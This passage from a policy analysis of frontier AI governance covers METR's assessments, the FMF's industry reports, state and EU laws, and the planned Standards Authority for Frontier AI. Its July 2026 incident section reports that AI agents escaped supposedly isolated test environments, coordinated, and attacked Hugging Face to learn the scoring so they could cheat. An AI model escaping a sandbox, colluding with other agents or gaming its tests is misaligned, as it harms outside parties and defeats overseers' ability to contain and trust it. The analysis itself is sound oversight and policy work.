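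METR had a less restrictive arrangement for its May 2026 report on the risk of AI agents causing harm inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and see non-public evidence. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. This protects secrets and leaves the judgement to the assessor, although a company can still weaken a conclusion by withholding the evidence for it.

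OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors. It says that payment never depends on the results and that some assessors decline it. METR does not take payment from developers for its independent assessments, but it accepts free use of their models. It can afford to refuse payment because it has other funding, including commitments of about $71 million raised in 2026. A smaller organisation might have to take money from the company it is assessing or not do the work. Even an assessor that refuses payment still depends on the developer, which can decline to invite a critic back.

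### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents in supposedly isolated environments. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. The attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored so that the agents could cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account of what they did. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to produce it.

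OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of agents' actions and unedited reasoning. The investigators also spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and also closed to its own researchers.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, and the first set of about 285 records came from a search for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set. METR says it learned much more each time and significantly revised its report. This is to OpenAI's credit, but it also shows the problem with providing only "minimum necessary" information, since nobody knew at the start how much that would be.

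The agreed scope allowed METR to investigate only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together between 26 June and 13 July, not whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the breach extended, or whether the planned fixes were adequate. These questions are central to the mitigations report, because sandboxing was supposed to limit the damage when other safeguards failed. For these hacking tests, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. There are sound reasons to test models that way, but the sandbox then has to contain them.

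OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that OpenAI also engaged outside advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and recommend improvements. Their work covered some of what METR could not examine, but it was part of OpenAI's own investigation.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR stated that, except where the text noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also disclosed that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. The investigators stood by their findings and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

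They also had to rely on OpenAI's technology to analyse the records, which were too long to read in full. They gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but said they might not have noticed if it had.

In a September letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) said he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the failures. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if companies would not agree to it. This criticism is compatible with METR's defence of the exercise,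 since OpenAI gave outsiders more access than most companies ever have but still chose the questions.

### The October 2026 dismissals

By early October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. In a statement on 9 October, OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

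The researchers give a different account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

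The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Korbak could have been authorised to speak with METR and still have shared something he should not have. OpenAI could also have applied a confidentiality rule more harshly because the disclosure was embarrassing. In its statement, OpenAI did not say what information was involved, so outsiders can't judge whether the rule protected a real secret.

The case does expose a gap in the FMF's guidance. The third-party report says assessors must protect confidential information, but not what a developer's employees may tell them or how to protect employees who answer in good faith. METR had relied on staff speaking openly to understand the July incident. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement over safety. If so, future assessors could learn less from the same formal access.

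METR continued to publish work on OpenAI after the dismissals. On 22 October, it released the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system. The testing may have taken place before the dismissals.

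## Can reports written by the industry serve as standards?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes international standards as documents developed by consensus, approved by a recognised body and reviewed every few years. The Frontier Model Forum's four reports don't fit that description, and the FMF doesn't present them as standards. They could still function as standards if regulators, auditors or courts treat them as the best available account of what a responsible developer does.

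### What the reports lack

A standard that a regulator can rely on normally has requirements specific enough to test, a drafting process open to the people it affects, a way to check who complies, and consequences for those who don't, such as losing a certificate or a contract. Even a respected standard can lack some of these. For example, ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, consists of guidelines that ISO did not write for certification. The FMF's reports have none of these features, though the FMF invites comments after publication.

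One norm, for example, is that developers should test a low-refusal model as well as the ordinary one. If a developer tests only the ordinary model, people outside the company might not find out, and the developer would face no consequences if they did.

The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues reduces part of this to the yes-or-no question of whether the developer's report specifies which safety mitigations were active during testing. A developer that tested only a heavily restricted model could still pass by disclosing that, because the standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. A standard for the tests themselves might require the developer to test a version that answers at least 95% of a fixed set of dangerous questions, give the records to an outside auditor, and postpone the release until it has done both. The 95% threshold is invented, but someone would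 have to choose one and defend it.

A more open process has begun. In June 2026, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited industry, government, academia and civil society to help draft a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI (*Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). The drafting body, INCITS, is an ANSI-accredited standards developer. The FMF's director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the project. ANSI's announcement does not mention the four reports.

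A formal standard may still take a long time to arrive or become outdated quickly. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, found significant ambiguity about what to standardise for advanced AI, when, and who should do it. ISO reviews its standards every five years, whereas Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in about five months.

### Who has used the reports

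The FMF itself made the clearest attempt to turn the reports into a standard. NIST, the US government's standards institute, was drafting a standard on testing and evaluating AI. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the FMF asked NIST to draw on "these and similar emerging practices" for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models, and to contribute the result to the international committee on AI standards. It singled out the capability and third-party reports.

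In the letter, the FMF claims more for the series than it does in the reports, referring to "the consensus we have developed through our technical report series". It also asks NIST to elaborate on marginal risk, though three months earlier, in the threshold report, it had called the choice of baseline an open question. NIST could describe marginal risk without settling that dispute, but a standard that set out only this approach would give one side official backing. The letter is evidence of what the FMF wanted, not evidence that NIST agreed.

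Researchers have cited the FMF mainly as a source on what the industry does. The Oxford researchers cite it on how frameworks work. McCaslin and colleagues cite it when observing that there seems to be more agreement on thresholds for chemical and biological risks than on many others. Neither group treats the FMF's recommendations as binding.

In the *Annual Letter from the Executive Director* of December 2025, Meserole wrote that the FMF had "played a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks". This is the organisation's assessment of its own influence, and similar wording elsewhere doesn't confirm it. Both California's law and the FMF use the term "frontier AI framework", but companies, governments and METR had been exchanging ideas and vocabulary since 2023.

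### How industry practice can gain legal force

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, according to METR's excerpts of the law. Each developer must describe, among other things, how it approaches capability thresholds and how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

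The law doesn't name the FMF or specify who decides when the industry has reached a consensus. Both developers and the state's lawyers could cite the FMF's reports as evidence of whether a developer's practice is normal. The reports can have a more direct legal effect because companies must comply with their own frameworks. If a company copies a practice from one of the reports into its framework, it has to follow that practice or face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Copying a sentence that says developers "may" do something doesn't commit the company to doing it.

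New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to review their safety protocols every year in light of factors including "industry best practices". Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

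The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a higher standard. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code defines best practice as the methods that providers of the riskiest models accept as best. Signatories commit to a state-of-the-art framework, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice, so a report on what developers "typically" do would be weak evidence of compliance. The Code is also more specific about thresholds. METR quotes a clause requiring measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A failure to meet that requirement would be easier to show than a failure to "appropriately mitigate" a risk.

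Industry practice can also matter in court even without a statute. American judges often treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, but they don't have to accept it as sufficient. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug companies didn't supply radios. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A developer that followed every practice in the FMF's reports might still lose a case on the same reasoning.

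The reports differ most from the law on outside checks. In its third-party report, the FMF recommends outside assessment "where appropriate". California requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Auditors will need a standard to measure against, because a company checked only against its own framework will pass easily if that framework is vague.

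### How outsiders score the members

In its December 2025 comparison, METR found that the policies of all six FMF members include capability thresholds, conditions for halting a release and an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. Of the six other companies with published policies, only G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has all three. Every member except Amazon also sets conditions for halting development. METR checked whether the policies included each element, but did not assess how good it was or whether the company followed it.

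Graders who judged quality were harsher. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had independent experts grade eight companies on 35 indicators for its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*. The indicators covered the companies' conduct as well as their documents. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D. The index did not cover Amazon or Microsoft.

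Stelling and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The researchers also calculated that a company adopting the best practices already found among the 12 frameworks would score 52%.

Both organisations favour stricter safety practice than companies now follow, and different criteria would have produced different numbers. The 52% figure is still useful because it depends less on how strictly the authors graded any one company. If companies copied one another, which the FMF hopes to encourage, they could improve a great deal but would still meet only about half the criteria.

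### The criticisms and the replies

Hardly any published criticism is about the four reports themselves. Most of it concerns company frameworks or self-regulation by the AI industry in general, and it applies to the reports only where they share those weaknesses.

The most obvious objection is the conflict of interest. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them". ARI adds that developers have weakened safety commitments over the past year. But it also concedes the main reply, that the frontier labs have deep technical expertise that should inform the rules. Without the developers' help, outsiders would struggle to learn what a filter costs to run or why a test plan had to change halfway through.

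That is a good argument for asking developers for evidence, but a much weaker one for letting them choose the pass mark, which depends on how much risk the public should bear. Under the scheme in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a federal regulator would set the standards, using industry practice as one input alongside government analysis and independent research. The FMF's reports would fit well into that scheme. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. Governments have interests of their own, so a standard isn't impartial just because officials write it instead of companies.

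Another worry is that a description of current practice will become a ceiling. Once the FMF has said what developers typically do, a company that does more may look excessive, and one that does the same can call itself responsible. Judging by SaferAI's figures, that ceiling would be low. In its defence, the FMF calls the capability report a snapshot and expects methods to change. It can't control how others use the text, but legal rules can be drafted to prevent a ceiling. The EU Code goes beyond accepted practice, and under ARI's proposal the standards could never fall below a level already set.

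Vague wording is also a problem, because almost any conduct satisfies it. The Oxford researchers trace some of this vagueness to the companies' own policies, which often don't explain why a company chose a threshold or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. The FMF can hardly harmonise details that its members haven't worked out. Common terms do make it easier to see where companies differ, as the cyber report's side-by-side list of thresholds showed, but readers still can't rank two companies that measure different things.

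The loudest complaint about exclusion has come from a competitor, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere. In September 2026, he accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere has its own interest in the matter, since costly rules would probably burden smaller companies more.

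Who takes part can also change which risks the rules cover. Cohere's framework, as METR summarises it, includes child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, neither of which is in the FMF's three domains. Civil society groups might add other risks, and developers of models with downloadable weights might object to safeguards that only work if the developer runs the model. The FMF could reply that it deals with extreme risks on purpose, and that a small group of companies with similar models can agree faster than an open committee. Speed matters in this field, but the FMF wrote in the threshold report that deciding on acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit requires "inclusive public discourse and diverse stakeholder input", which a closed working group can't supply.

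Finally, voluntary norms may give governments an excuse not to legislate. On 29 September 2026, the White House published an AI safety accord signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments, which focus on independent audits and internal controls, as voluntary. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) concludes that the US will stick to self-regulation for major developers. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a positive step in many ways. More pledges followed in December, when companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed ten principles drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, according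 to *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse).

The history only partly supports this criticism. Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and by 2026 California required them. The voluntary practice gave California's legislators something concrete to regulate. At the federal level, it may be serving as a substitute for regulation, but there is no sign that the FMF's reports in particular persuaded anyone not to regulate.

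### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the FMF's members now want a body with more power. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would test frontier models before release. It could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money for technical talent and large-scale testing.

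Hassabis based his plan on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers. The industry pays for FINRA, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Under the plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that wanted to regulate themselves, initially asked for federal involvement. The White House considered a public-private regulator, and officials drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarises reporting by The Information, attributes this to public opposition from the heads of Meta (also an FMF member) and Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

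The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already talking when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later. By 24 September the plan had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and a target date of late 2026 or early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that SAFA would operate without government oversight.

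SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The founders had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some people in the working group doubted that it had the resources to do enough.

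| | FMF | SAFA, as planned in September 2026 | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervision | None | None | Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Rules | Describes and recommends practices | Would set standards for testing and incident reports | Writes binding rules for brokers |
| Checks | None in the reports | Would accredit auditors; own testing undecided | Examines firms |
| Penalties | None in the reports | Not announced | Fines, suspension and expulsion |

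Compared with the FMF, SAFA would add testable rules and people qualified to check them, two things the reports most clearly lack, but it would not add much independence. FINRA can discipline brokers because the law requires most firms that deal with the public to belong to it, so a broker that dislikes a ruling can't just leave. SAFA's founders had not decided how membership would work. A company could refuse to join, or leave when a standard became inconvenient, unless a law required membership.

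In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published before SAFA had a name, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy warned about how such a body would be funded. They compared it to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA partly addresses this problem with a board on which public members outnumber industry members. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would go further and fund the writing of safety standards entirely from outside the industry, while companies paid for shared testing tools. This would keep the developers' expertise and much of their money without letting them set the pass mark.

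The plan also revived the argument about who should help write the rules. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to competitors, especially open-source ones, that had not helped write the rules. One person who had worked with the FMF doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new body.

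The working group had discussed possible leaders, including former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and possible scientific advisers, including METR founder Beth Barnes. Not all the candidates had been approached. By early December 2026, the three companies had not announced a launch.
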